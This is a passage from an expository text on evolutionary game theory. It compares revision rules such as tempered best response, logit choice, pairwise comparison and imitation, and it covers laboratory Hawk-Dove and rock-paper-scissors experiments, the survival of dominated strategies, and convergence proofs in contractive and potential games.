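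The procedure also yields rules that nobody had studied. Suppose each strategy comes to mind independently with probability one half, conditional on at least one doing so, and the switching cost is zero. A reviser playing C then moves to A with probability 4/7 and to B with probability 2/7. These probabilities depend only on the ranking of the payoffs, so they would be the same if A's payoff were 300. Zusai calls this the ordinal better-reply dynamic.

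### Three properties

Here, a rule is sign-preserving if players never switch to a strategy that pays less than their current one. Sandholm's stricter definition also requires a positive chance of switching to every strategy that pays more. The tempered rule meets the first definition but not Sandholm's, since nobody moves from C to B. Sign preservation concerns individual moves, so a single reviser who knowingly moves from A to C violates it.

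| Rule | Sign-preserving? | Does the current strategy matter? | Can an unused strategy appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | yes | no | yes, if it is best |
| Tempered best response | yes | yes | yes, if it is best |
| Logit | no | no | yes, always |
| Pairwise comparison | yes | yes | yes, if it beats a strategy in use |
| Proportional imitation | yes | yes | no |
| Imitation, Fermi function | no | yes | no |

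The entries can be combined in other ways. A player could draw a candidate from the list and accept it with the Fermi probability, which would bring unused strategies back. Or she could weight the logit probabilities by population shares, as in the imitative logit dynamic of Björnerstedt and Weibull, where a reviser keeps meeting people until she finds one worth copying. In the example with λ = 1, she ends up on A with probability 59.7 per cent, on B with 32.9 and on C with 7.4, whatever she played before. She can never end up on a strategy that nobody uses. If players mostly imitate but occasionally consider a strategy from the list, a superior strategy that nobody uses can start to spread.

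### Learning payoffs by trying

All the rules so far assume that players know the payoffs they compare. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) drop this assumption in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*. In their model, a revising player need not know that she is playing a game. She selects some strategies, tries each a fixed number of times against newly drawn opponents, and adopts the one with the highest total payoff.

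Luck then causes mistakes whose frequency does not depend on the size of the payoff gap. Suppose a safe strategy always pays 1, and a risky one pays 3 against another risky player and nothing against a safe one. If 40 per cent of the population play risky, it pays 1.2 on average, so it is the better strategy. But a reviser who tries each strategy once will see risky pay nothing 60 per cent of the time, and so pick safe. If the payoff of 3 is raised to 300, risky pays 120 on average, but revisers still pick safe 60 per cent of the time. Under logit choice with any positive precision, the same increase would make the mistake rarer. In the original game, trying each strategy twice reduces the mistake rate to 36 per cent, and trying each a thousand times reduces it almost to zero.

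In *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection* (Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux, 2015), players observe a few opponents' actions and choose a best response to that sample. They know the payoffs but misjudge the population state. With a sample of one opponent, they make mistakes at the same 60 per cent rate in the safe and risky game.

Proportional imitation is less sensitive to luck. Schlag showed that the population still follows the replicator dynamic if players compare payoffs from single matches. As derived above, the net flow between two strategies is proportional to their payoff difference, so good and bad luck cancel on average.

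### Different tastes can look like random choice

Suppose now that nobody makes mistakes, but each driver in the road game has her own fixed liking for each road, perhaps because she lives close to the side road or hates traffic lights. Her payoff from road i is πᵢ(x) + θᵢ, where θᵢ is her fixed liking for that road. Every reviser chooses the road that is best for her.

1. At any state x, let pᵢ(x) be the share of the population for whom strategy i is best. If tastes vary smoothly enough, hardly anybody is indifferent.
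2. Revision opportunities come equally often to people of every taste and on every strategy. In a short time dt, revisers amounting to pᵢ(x)·dt of the population choose i.
3. In the same time, revisers amounting to xᵢ·dt give up i or choose it afresh.
4. The share of i therefore changes at the rate dxᵢ/dt = pᵢ(x) − xᵢ.

The last line has the form of a smoothed best response dynamic, and if tastes follow the double exponential distribution, pᵢ is the logit formula. The random shocks of logit choice and the fixed tastes of these drivers lead to the same population path. Ely and Sandholm (2004), in *Evolution in Bayesian Games I*, proved the general result. They start from the distribution of strategies at each taste and show that the population shares at one moment determine the shares at all later times. They also show that even slight diversity in tastes ensures a single path from each starting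 point, which exact best response with identical players does not guarantee.

Random choice and fixed tastes can produce the same shares but different individual behaviour. Suppose a population is at rest with payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 and logit shares of 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent. If choice is random, about 43 per cent of revisions change a player's strategy, and these changes cancel out. If tastes are fixed and everyone has found her best strategy, nobody switches. A researcher therefore has to follow individuals to distinguish mistakes from tastes.

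The shares can also stay constant while individuals are still moving to the choices that suit them. If each road starts with the right number of drivers but the wrong drivers, they swap roads without changing the shares, and 37 per cent of the original mismatch remains after one unit of time. Who does what can matter as much as the totals. In an auction, for example, the distribution of bids does not show whether the bidder who values the object most wins it.

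The result requires revising players to switch at the same rate regardless of how much they would gain. Tempering removes this condition, and Zusai points out that people with different tastes then switch at different rates. Suppose half the players would gain 0.8 by using L instead of R, the other half would gain 0.2 by using R instead of L, and everybody starts on the strategy that is worse for them. Under best response, the two groups switch equally fast and the shares stay at one half. Under the tempered rule with Q(gap) = gap, L gains players at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 and loses them at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2, so its share initially rises at a rate of 0.3. If everybody instead started on the strategy that is better for them, the shares would also be one half each but would not change.

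## Steady states and the fate of dominated strategies

The road game has one Nash equilibrium, with two thirds of the drivers on the main road, but some of the rules described so far allow other steady states. Dividing the payoffs by 90 makes the differences easiest to see. The first strategy's advantage over the second is then 2/3 − x, where x is the share of players using the first, and a payoff gap of 0.05 equals four and a half minutes of travel time.

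### Where each rule comes to rest

Under the tempered rule, a strategy that is not best loses players and gains none. If every positive gap triggers some switching, this outflow stops only when nobody uses the strategy. Every strategy in use at a steady state is therefore a best strategy, so the state is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium is a steady state, because nobody there has a reason to switch. This holds however small Q is at positive gaps. If only one reviser in a million responds to a gap of 0.001, the population still moves, though it may move too slowly to notice.

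A minimum switching cost of 0.05 leaves a band of steady states, as in the shortcut example. Here the band runs from 0.617 to 0.717, and a population that starts outside it approaches the nearer edge.

Under pairwise comparison, the population also rests only at Nash equilibria. Nobody switches to the strategy with the lowest payoff among those in use, because everyone else's payoff is already at least as high. If any available strategy has a higher payoff, some players switch away from the lowest one. The population can therefore rest only if the lowest-payoff strategy in use is a best response, which means every strategy in use is a best response.

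This argument fails for imitators because they can only copy strategies already in use. Under the replicator dynamic, the population is at a steady state whenever all strategies in use earn the same payoff, even if an unused one would earn more. In the example, the steady states are x = 0, x = 2/3 and x = 1. At x = 0, the first strategy would earn 2/3 more than the second, but nobody uses it, so nobody can copy it. The steady states at 0 and 1 are unstable. Starting from x = 0, if one player in a thousand tries the first strategy, half the population uses it after about 13.5 units of time.

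Under logit choice, the population cannot rest at 2/3. Payoffs are equal there, so revisers split evenly between the two strategies, and the more popular one loses more players than it gains. Its share falls until its payoff advantage attracts as many players as leave:

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2/3 − x)))

This equation has x on both sides, so we solve it by trial. At λ = 5, putting x = 0.59 into the right side gives 0.595, so the solution is slightly above 0.59, at 0.592. At λ = 20 it is 0.638. For moderate or high precision, the distance from 2/3 is roughly 0.69/(λ + 4.5), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, the ratio of the Nash shares. The shift is always towards equal shares, so there would be no shift in a game with a Nash share of one half.

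| Rule | Steady shares of the first strategy |
|---|---|
| Best response | 0.667 |
| Tempered, every gap triggers some switching | 0.667 |
| Tempered, minimum cost 0.05 | anything from 0.617 to 0.717 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.667 |
| Replicator | 0, 0.667 and 1 |
| Logit, λ = 20 | 0.638 |
| Logit, λ = 5 | 0.592 |

A population at 0.62 could thus consist of players who are reluctant to switch or of logit players, who choose partly at random. Starting the population above 2/3 would help distinguish the two, since reluctant players would stop before reaching 2/3 and logit players would return to 0.62. Tracking individuals would also help, since only logit players would keep switching.

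### Hawks and doves in the laboratory

Experimenters have looked for these steady states in Hawk-Dove, a game in which two players contest a resource. A Hawk fights for it and a Dove gives way. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) uses a version in which a Hawk earns 15 against a Dove and 0 against another Hawk, while a Dove earns 3 against a Hawk and 9 against another Dove. If a share s of her opponents are Hawks, a player earns 15 − 15s as a Hawk and 9 − 6s as a Dove. Hawk's advantage is 6 − 9s, or 9(2/3 − s), which is the example above with payoffs nine times as large.

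In a single population, the equilibrium has two thirds Hawks and everyone earns 5, although in a population of Doves everyone would earn 9. The outcome changes when there are two populations and members of each meet only members of the other. Once the first has more than two thirds Hawks, Dove has the higher payoff in the second. As Doves spread in the second population, Hawk's payoff in the first rises relative to Dove's. The mixed state remains a Nash equilibrium, but a small difference between the populations grows until one consists of Hawks earning 15 and the other of Doves earning 3. Any dynamic in which the strategy with the higher payoff always gains players leads to this outcome.

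The experiment had eight sessions, seven with twelve students and one with ten. Each session had twenty periods of two minutes. The computer gave each player a random action at the start of each period. Players could then change their action at any time and immediately see the effect on their earnings. Each session used one population for ten periods and two for the other ten. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but nobody told the players which was in use.

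With one population, the Hawk share rose to about two thirds within seconds, and the estimate for the end of a period is 69 per cent. With two populations it ended at 58 per cent, about halfway between two thirds and the predicted one half. The gap in Hawk play between the more and the less hawkish group was 60 percentage points with two populations and 23 with one. The 23-point gap is about what chance would produce, since two groups of six people who each play Hawk with probability 2/3 differ by 21 points on average. Splitting the players into two populations raised total earnings from 55 to 77 per cent of the maximum and made earnings much less equal.

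Oprea and colleagues also measured the share of players using the better-paid strategy at each moment. It reached about 80 per cent with two populations but stayed near 60 per cent with one, without improving. Payoffs in the one-population treatment were nearly equal, so players had little incentive to switch. Tempered and logit players would both behave this way, so the finding counts against exact best response but does not distinguish between the two alternatives.

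### Between one population and two

Many real contests fall between the one-population and two-population models, as when traders bargain with both neighbours and visitors. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, define a player's payoff as a weighted average of her payoffs against the other population, with weight κ, and against her own, with weight 1 − κ. Setting κ to 0 gives the one-population model, and setting it to 1 gives the two-population model.

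To see when the populations separate, suppose the first has a share s + δ of Hawks and the second s − δ. A member of the first population then faces a Hawk share of

(1 − κ)(s + δ) + κ(s − δ) = s + (1 − 2κ)δ

If κ is below one half, a member of the population with more Hawks faces more Hawks than the average. Hawk therefore has a lower payoff for her than for members of the other population, and the difference in Hawk shares between the populations shrinks. If κ is above one half, the difference grows. The populations can remain completely separated, with one all Hawks and the other all Doves, only if κ exceeds 2/3, because each Dove then faces a Hawk share of κ and would otherwise prefer to switch. Between 1/2 and 2/3, one population should play only Hawk and the other should mix. At κ = 0.6, the mixing population should have one sixth Hawks.

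The Düsseldorf experiment used the same payoffs as the Santa Cruz experiment. It had 144 participants in six sessions, with two populations of twelve in each. Each session ran six values of κ for 210 seconds each, in an order that differed between sessions. The table shows the difference in Hawk share between the two populations over the last minute. The logit column is an illustrative calculation with a precision of 1 per payoff unit, which was not fitted to these data.

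| κ | Replicator | Logit, λ = 1 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0 | about 0.15 in three sessions; 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.45 in one session, 0.70 to 0.95 in the others |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 on average |

The replicator dynamic predicts the broad pattern correctly, but it predicts too much separation between the populations at a coupling of κ = 0.6. Under logit choice, random errors weaken the feedback between the populations, so they split only at a stronger coupling. At λ = 1, the split begins at κ ≈ 0.74.

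The experiment differed from the replicator prediction in two further ways. Where theory predicted a mixed state, players chose Hawk less than two thirds of the time. And at κ = 1 the hawkish population played Hawk more than 99 per cent of the time in five sessions out of six, while the dovish one always kept some Hawks, at times almost 20 per cent. The logit calculation has the same asymmetry, with 99.6 per cent Hawks in the hawkish population and 4.9 per cent in the dovish one, because a player who chooses the wrong strategy gives up a payoff of 6 in the first and only 3 in the second. With the same precision, the calculation for a single population gives a Hawk share of 61.5 per cent, also below two thirds.

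Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017) made this comparison systematically in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk–dove game*. With noise added, best response predicts less Hawk play near the one-population case and weaker polarisation near the two-population case, neither of which the replicator dynamic predicts. They found both effects in their data.

Other explanations also fit. Risk aversion would reduce Hawk play, since a Hawk's earnings vary more than a Dove's, and so would a preference for the fair outcome in which both players are Doves. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some players in the dovish group refuse to accept the low payoff and play Hawk in the hope of reversing the roles. A minimum switching cost would stop a population that starts near one half before it reaches two thirds, but the shares would then settle, and the Düsseldorf shares kept fluctuating. The Santa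 Cruz one-population groups, with the same payoffs, ended slightly above two thirds, which logit choice would not produce. The reduced Hawk play in mixed states is therefore weaker evidence for logit choice than the incomplete polarisation, which appeared in both laboratories.

Whether two populations separate depends on the rule players use to choose strategies. *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2025) shows that the populations can settle at a mixed state if players choose based on the payoffs from a few past encounters.

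### Strategies that are always worse

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy pays more at every population state. Call the smallest such difference the margin, m. Avoiding dominated strategies is about the least that game theory asks of a rational player, and one might expect any sensible dynamic to remove them. Tempered best response does, and the proof is short:

1. A dominated strategy is never best, so it has no inflow.
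2. Its payoff gap is always at least m, so its players leave at a rate of at least Q(m), which is positive.
3. Hence dx/dt ≤ −Q(m)x, and the share x(t) is at most x(0)e^(−Q(m)t).

With Q(gap) = gap and a margin of 0.1, the dominated strategy's share falls to a hundredth of its initial value within 46 units of time, compared with 4.6 under best response. The proof does not require the population to converge. It also covers a strategy dominated only by a fixed mixture of strategies, because at every state at least one strategy in the mixture has a payoff at least as high as the mixture's.

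The second step fails if the minimum switching cost exceeds the payoff margin. Suppose there are only two strategies, one has a payoff 0.03 higher than the other whatever people do, and switching always costs at least 0.05. Then nobody ever switches, and any mixture of the two is a steady state.

Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of the dominated strategy to the dominating one shrinks at a rate equal to their payoff difference, so the dominated strategy disappears if both are present at the start. If everybody uses the dominated strategy, it stays. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) gives a condition, convex monotonicity, that is sufficient and almost necessary for eliminating strategies dominated only by a mixture. It requires that whenever a mixture earns more than a strategy, the average growth rate of the mixture's components exceeds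 that strategy's growth rate.

Logit players never abandon a dominated strategy altogether, but there is a limit to how often they choose it. They pick it at most e^(−λm) times as often as the strategy that dominates it, and the two probabilities add up to at most one, so its long-run share cannot exceed

1 / (1 + e^(λm))

With a margin of 0.1, the limit is 38 per cent at λ = 5, 12 per cent at λ = 20 and 0.7 per cent at λ = 50. If the margin is tiny, even precise players choose the two strategies about equally often, and the limit is close to 50 per cent.

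### A near-copy of Scissors

Under pairwise comparison, the only steady states are Nash equilibria, where nobody uses a dominated strategy. But a dominated strategy can survive in a population that never reaches a steady state. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors where the payoff is 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Almost every population in this game ends up cycling under pairwise comparison. The paper then adds a fourth strategy, Twin, a copy of Scissors whose payoff is always d lower.

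Suppose d = 0.1 and the shares are 0.1 for Rock, 0.6 for Paper, 0.2 for Scissors and 0.1 for Twin. The payoffs are then −0.9, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose also that the switching probability is a quarter of the payoff difference under every rule, and that a pairwise player draws one of the other three strategies with equal probability. A revising Paper player who draws Twin would gain 0.8 by switching, and so switches with probability 0.2, without comparing Twin with Scissors.

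| Rule | Growth rate of Scissors | Growth rate of Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Tempered best response | +0.85 | −0.025 |
| Replicator | +0.17 | +0.145 |
| Pairwise comparison | +0.28 | +0.49 |

Under pairwise comparison, Scissors and Twin attract nearly the same number of newcomers, but Twin starts with half as many players, so it grows proportionally faster. Under imitation, Twin loses this advantage because imitators are half as likely to meet a Twin player as a Scissors player. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, explain the difference by the general principle that rules that bring in unused strategies favour rare ones.

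Twin loses players at other times. They switch slowly to Scissors, whose payoff is 0.1 higher, and when Rock becomes common, players leave both strategies. But each time Paper becomes common again, more players switch to Twin. Hofbauer and Sandholm computed how large a handicap d Twin can withstand, and found that it survives handicaps that are large compared with the payoff of 1 for a win. With the payoffs above, at least 10 per cent of the population repeatedly returns to Twin for d up to 0.31, at least 5 per cent for d up to 0.47, and at least 1 per cent for d up to 0.66.

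Their main theorem is that for every dynamic meeting four conditions, there is a game in which a dominated strategy survives from most starting points. The conditions are that the motion changes continuously with payoffs and shares, growth rates correlate positively with payoffs, the population rests only at Nash equilibria, and an unused best strategy gains players whenever the population is not at equilibrium.

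The theorem does not apply to tempered best response because, with three or more strategies, the dynamic still turns suddenly, which breaks the first condition. Hofbauer and Sandholm argue that only people with extremely accurate information could behave so abruptly, and the objection has force here. The Paper player in the example switches with probability only 0.225, but when she does, she always distinguishes a payoff of 0.4 from one of 0.3, and would do the same if the payoffs were 0.4 and 0.3999. Reluctance to switch does not remove Twin on its own, and the three-line proof also depends on players always choosing the best strategy when they switch.

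If movers make small mistakes, Twin can become common again. Hofbauer and Sandholm simulated the logit dynamic in the same game and found that Twin's share repeatedly rises to nearly 2/7 when both the noise and the handicap are very small. That is about half of the 4/7 peak that Scissors would reach under exact best response, because logit players who cannot tell Scissors and Twin apart split almost evenly between them.

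The result that imitation eliminates dominated strategies is just as fragile. With nine tenths of the weight on proportional imitation and one tenth on pairwise comparison, a dominated near-copy of a strategy survives in a rock-paper-scissors game where a loss lowers the payoff only slightly more than a win raises it. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that dominated strategies can survive even under pure imitation, by constructing plausible rules that favour rare or common strategies.

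Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people who notice a strategy is always worse will stop using it, but doubt that people always notice. In a game with many strategies and many players, recognising that one strategy is dominated means comparing its payoff with another's in every situation that could arise. A player who only occasionally compares two current payoffs may never do this.

### A strategy called Dumb

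Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), in *Testing the TASP*, studied a related question in the laboratory. They added a fourth strategy, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. Despite the name, Dumb is not dominated. It pays 90 against each of the other three and 0 against itself, while the others pay 20 against Dumb. In one version a win pays 120, a tie 90 and a loss 0. Dumb is never the best reply to an opponent who always plays the same strategy, but against one who plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often, it pays 90 and each of the others pays 70. In the only Nash equilibrium, half the population plays Dumb and a sixth plays each of the others.

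In the second version of the game, a win is worth 150 and a tie 60. Rock, Paper and Scissors still earn 70 on average against an even mixture of the three, so the Nash equilibrium is unchanged. The logit equilibrium at any given precision is also unchanged, with between a quarter and a half of the population on Dumb. The versions differ in whether learning leads to the equilibrium. With the first set of payoffs, players who best respond to their recent experience should drift away from it into a cycle in which Dumb disappears. With the second set, they should converge to it, and Dumb should be common.

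In the main experiment, 144 people in groups of twelve each played one version 80 times against randomly chosen opponents. The experimenters also varied the stakes, paying either $5 or $2 for every 100 points.

| Payoffs | Stakes | Share of choices on Dumb |
|---|---|---|
| Learning should lead away from equilibrium | high | 26% |
| Learning should lead away from equilibrium | low | 37% |
| Learning should lead to equilibrium | high | 38% |
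| Learning should lead to equilibrium | low | 42% |

Players chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high stakes, as the learning theory predicted. Neither Nash nor logit equilibrium explains this result. But Dumb did not disappear, and in the unstable game its share tended to rise over the 80 periods. In six longer sessions of 160 periods, all with high stakes, its share was 33 to 40 per cent in the second half of the unstable game and higher in the stable one.

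Cason and colleagues attribute much of this to weak responses to payoffs. Their estimates of λ from several learning models range from about 0.01 to 0.07 per point, whereas in theory the cycle appears only above 0.17. Below that value, even the unstable game should settle at its logit equilibrium. At the estimated values of λ, that equilibrium has between 27 and 34 per cent of the population on Dumb, which is more than the high-stakes players of the unstable game chose and less than everyone else did. The estimates also did not rise with the stakes, although under logit choice, paying two and a half times as much per point should have multiplied λ by the same factor.

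## Why play converges when payoffs push back against deviations

Cason and colleagues' two versions of the game with Dumb have the same Nash equilibrium, but learning should lead to it in only one. Whether play converges depends largely on how payoffs change once some players have switched. When drivers crowd onto the main road, it slows down, and some of them switch back. Economists have long supposed that this feedback is enough to restore an equilibrium, provided people respond to incentives. Zusai proves this for the tempered rule and shows which assumptions the proof needs, one of which imitation violates.

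### Games in which a move spoils itself

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, gave the push an exact form. Take any two population states x and y. For each strategy, multiply the change in its share by the change in its payoff, and add up the products. The game is contractive if the sum is never positive:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)(πᵢ(y) − πᵢ(x)) ≤ 0

If the sum is negative whenever x and y differ, the game is strictly contractive. The strategies people move to may become better or worse, but on balance they must not improve more than the strategies people leave.

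If a share d of all drivers in the road game moves from the side road to the main road, the main road's payoff falls by 36d and the side road's rises by 54d. The sum is then d × (−36d) + (−d) × 54d = −90d², so the game is strictly contractive. A war of attrition is also contractive. Two players wait for a prize, both lose payoff until one gives up, and the one who waits longer takes the prize.

Hofbauer and Sandholm called these games stable. *Dissipativity Tools for Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Population Games* (2020) uses the newer name, contractive, because play can still cycle in them under some revision rules. The condition is not necessary for convergence either, but it does restrict the equilibria. Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma recall in *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (2025) that any mixture of two Nash equilibria of a contractive game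 is also an equilibrium, and that a strictly contractive game has only one.

The condition also accounts for the threshold in the Hawk-Dove game with coupled populations. Let κ again be the weight on payoffs against the other population, and let z₁ and z₂ be the changes in the two populations' Hawk shares. The sum is then −9[(1 − κ)(z₁² + z₂²) + 2κz₁z₂]. When the shares change by equal amounts in opposite directions, z₂ = −z₁ and the sum equals −18(1 − 2κ)z₁². This is positive when κ exceeds one half, which is also the threshold above which the populations should separate in theory.

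### Evolutionarily stable states and potential games

John Maynard Smith and George Price had an older idea of a payoff push, which concerns one state rather than a whole game. Suppose pairs of players meet at random. A state x is evolutionarily stable if two conditions hold for every other state y:

- Players distributed as in y earn no more against x than players distributed as in x do.
- If they earn the same against x, then x earns more against y than y earns against itself.

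The second condition means that a small group of newcomers who do equally well at first will do worse as they become more common.

The main example from here on is rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 2 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. An even mixture of the three strategies earns 1/3 against any population. Every uneven population earns less than 1/3 against itself; a population of Rock players, for example, earns 0. The even mixture is therefore evolutionarily stable. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that a matching game is strictly contractive across all population states if it has an interior evolutionarily stable state, meaning one where people use all the strategies.

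When an evolutionarily stable state lies on the boundary, where some strategies are unused, convergence to it is guaranteed only from nearby states. For example, in the coordination game where strategies 1 and 2 earn x₁ and 2x₂, everybody using strategy 1 is an evolutionarily stable state, because a few users of strategy 2 earn less than everyone else. But if more than a third of the population uses strategy 2, that strategy earns more.

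A potential game is one in which a single function f of the population state summarizes everybody's incentives, because each strategy's payoff is the rate at which f rises with that strategy's share. Such a function exists if an additional user of strategy j affects the payoff of strategy i exactly as much as an additional user of i affects j. For the road game, with m and s for the shares on the main and side roads,

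f = 34m − 18m² + 28s − 27s²

The function 34m − 18m² + 28s − 27s² has the two payoffs, 34 − 36m and 28 − 54s, as its derivatives with respect to m and s. Since s = 1 − m, it equals 21 − 45(m − 2/3)², which peaks at the equilibrium, m = 2/3. The drivers' total payoff is a different function and peaks at a slightly different split.

A potential game is contractive when its potential f is concave (dome-shaped). The coordination game has the potential ½x₁² + x₂², which is bowl-shaped, so the game is not contractive. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential, because more Paper hurts Rock while more Rock helps Paper.

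| Game | Contractive? | Potential game? |
|---|---|---|
| Two roads | strictly | yes |
| Coordination, payoffs x₁ and 2x₂ | no | yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors, win 2, loss −1 | strictly | no |
| Rock-paper-scissors, win 1, loss −1 | yes, the sum is always zero | no |
| Rock-paper-scissors, win 1, loss −2 | no | no |

### Climbing the potential

In potential games, play converges under weak conditions on the revision rule. By the chain rule, the potential f changes at the rate Σᵢ πᵢ(dxᵢ/dt), which is the total gain to switching players at current payoffs. If this sum is positive whenever the population moves, a property called positive correlation, f rises until the population rests. If the rule also rests only at Nash equilibria, the population approaches one from any starting point.

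Tempered best response satisfies positive correlation because every player who switches gains. Pairwise comparison also has both properties. Under the replicator dynamic, the sum equals the variance of payoffs in the population, so f also rises. But the population can get stuck where nobody uses a better strategy, because there is no one to copy.

Logit players sometimes switch to a strategy with a lower payoff. A logit population that starts at the road game's equilibrium, where f is at its maximum, moves away from it, and f falls. Logit choice instead increases the sum of f and 1/λ times the entropy of the population state. In the road game, this sum is highest at the logit equilibrium.

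A rule can also lose positive correlation when players revise at different rates. *Excess Payoff Evolutionary Dynamics With Strategy-Dependent Revision Rates* (Kara and Martins, 2022) studies workers who choose a new task only when they finish the old one, so those on short tasks revise more often. The workers follow an excess payoff rule, moving to strategies that pay more than the population average. Suppose half the workers earn 0, half earn 3/4, and a third task that nobody does pays 1/2. The average is 3/8, and the probability of moving to a task equals its excess over that average. Some of the best-paid workers then move to the task paying 1/2, because it is above average.

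If those workers revise sixteen times as often as the others, together they lose 0.25 per unit of time, while the workers who leave the worst task gain only 0.17, so switching lowers payoffs on balance. Kara and Martins restore positive correlation by replacing the population average with the average payoff of the workers who are revising. Tempered players don't need this change, because differences in revision rates cannot turn their individual gains into an overall loss.

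### What players still stand to gain

Proving convergence in a game without a potential requires some other quantity that moves in one direction. Hofbauer and Sandholm had to construct a different one for each revision rule. In *Net gains in evolutionary dynamics*, Zusai gives a common method, which is to sum the gains players still expect from their next revision, net of switching costs.

When a tempered player switches, her net gain is her payoff gap minus the switching cost she has drawn. When she stays, it is zero. On average this comes to

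g(gap) = ∫₀^gap Q(c) dc

The integral appears because a slightly larger gap benefits her only when she switches, which she does with probability Q(gap). So g starts at zero and has slope Q. If switching costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then Q(gap) = gap and g is half the square of the gap. A player with a gap of 0.3 switches 30 per cent of the time and gains 0.15 on average when she does, after subtracting the switching cost, so g is 0.045.

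Total net gain is the sum over strategies, weighted by their shares:

G = Σᵢ xᵢ g(π* − πᵢ)

G is never negative. If it is zero, every strategy in use has a gap at which nobody would switch, so the population is at rest. Conversely, nobody has a positive net gain at rest, so G is zero there. This holds even when steady states and Nash equilibria differ. For example, with a minimum switching cost of 0.05, G is zero throughout the band of steady states around the equilibrium of the road game.

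Subtracting the cost matters because the gross gain, which leaves it out, can rise when it should fall. In the main example, with 50 per cent of players on Rock, 20 on Paper and 30 on Scissors, the payoffs are 0.4, 0.7 and −0.1, so Rock's gap is 0.3 and Scissors' is 0.8. If every switch costs exactly 0.31, only Scissors players switch at first, and as they do, Rock's gap widens. Within a hundredth of a time unit it passes 0.31, and the Rock players, half the population, become willing to switch. The gross gain then jumps from about 0.24 to about 0.39. Total net gain does not jump, because the Rock players' net gain is almost zero when they first become willing to switch.

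### Three effects on the total

As the population moves, G can change for three reasons.

1. *Payoffs change.* A player whose gap grows has more to gain. Adding up over everybody, with each gap's change weighted by the number of players who switch because of it, gives Σᵢ (dxᵢ/dt)(dπᵢ/dt). This is the payoff effect. It is the sum in the definition of a contractive game, taken for two neighbouring states on the path, so in such a game it cannot be positive.
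2. *Players change strategy.* A tempered player who switches arrives at a best strategy, where her remaining gain is zero. The population loses whatever she still stood to gain. This is the switching effect, −Σᵢ xᵢ Q(π* − πᵢ) g(π* − πᵢ), and it is negative unless the population is at rest.
3. *The strategies that players consider may change.* Tempered players always consider the whole list, so for them this availability effect is zero.

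In a contractive game, G therefore falls until the population comes to rest, so it is a Lyapunov function. Since Q is positive at every positive gap, the only resting points are Nash equilibria, and the population approaches the set of these equilibria from any starting point. If the game is strictly contractive, that set contains a single state.

In the main example, with Q(gap) = gap for gaps up to 1, a Rock player's expected net gain is 0.045 and a Scissors player's is 0.32. Hence

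G = 0.5 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.1185

Rock loses players at the rate 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Scissors at 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Paper gains both flows, 0.39 in all. The movement changes the payoffs of Rock, Paper and Scissors at the rates −0.87, −0.06 and +0.93. The payoff effect is

(−0.15)(−0.87) + (0.39)(−0.06) + (−0.24)(0.93) = −0.116

and the switching effect is −0.15 × 0.045 − 0.24 × 0.32 = −0.084. G falls at a rate of 0.200.

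Rock players become worse off throughout, and their gap grows by 0.81 per unit of time. The gap of Scissors players shrinks by 0.99, and more of them are about to switch, so the total incentive to switch falls. A contractive game guarantees this decline in the total, but an individual player's incentive can still grow.

The payoff effect also affects how fast the population settles. In the zero-sum version, where a win gives 1 and a loss gives −1, the payoff effect is exactly zero. That leaves only the switching effect, which fades quickly near equilibrium because few players switch and each has little left to gain. With Q(gap) = gap, G takes several tens of time units to fall a hundredfold from 0.04. In the main example, a hundredfold fall near equilibrium takes at most about seven.

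G can be computed without knowing where the equilibrium is, so researchers can use it to check convergence numerically. Transport engineers have used it to confirm that simulated travellers settle on departure times. If some players use the tempered rule and others compare pairs of strategies, G can still be used by adding the two groups' totals.

### What the premises exclude

Zusai's proof requires that people gain when they switch strategies, that the strategies they can choose from do not depend on the population state, and that payoffs push back against deviations.

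Logit players violate the first premise. Zusai accounts for them by treating the entropy penalty used to derive logit choice as a kind of switching cost. Populations of logit players converge to a logit equilibrium in every contractive game, as Hofbauer and Sandholm had already proved in 2007.

The weaker requirement that suffices in potential games, that switches gain on average (positive correlation), does not guarantee convergence in contractive games. Hofbauer and Sandholm constructed a rule that satisfies it but fails to converge in some of these games. They explain that if a population moved exactly in the direction of its payoffs, its distance from the equilibrium of a contractive game would never increase. Positive correlation only requires the population to move within 90 degrees of that direction, and many of the directions this allows lead away from the equilibrium.

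They closed the gap with a mathematical condition called integrability, which requires the switching rates to be the slopes of a single function. Sandholm later acknowledged that it was unclear what this condition meant for behaviour. Zusai's assumptions about costs and available options are easier to interpret as statements about people. Neither set of assumptions implies the other, so the net-gain proof does not make integrability redundant.

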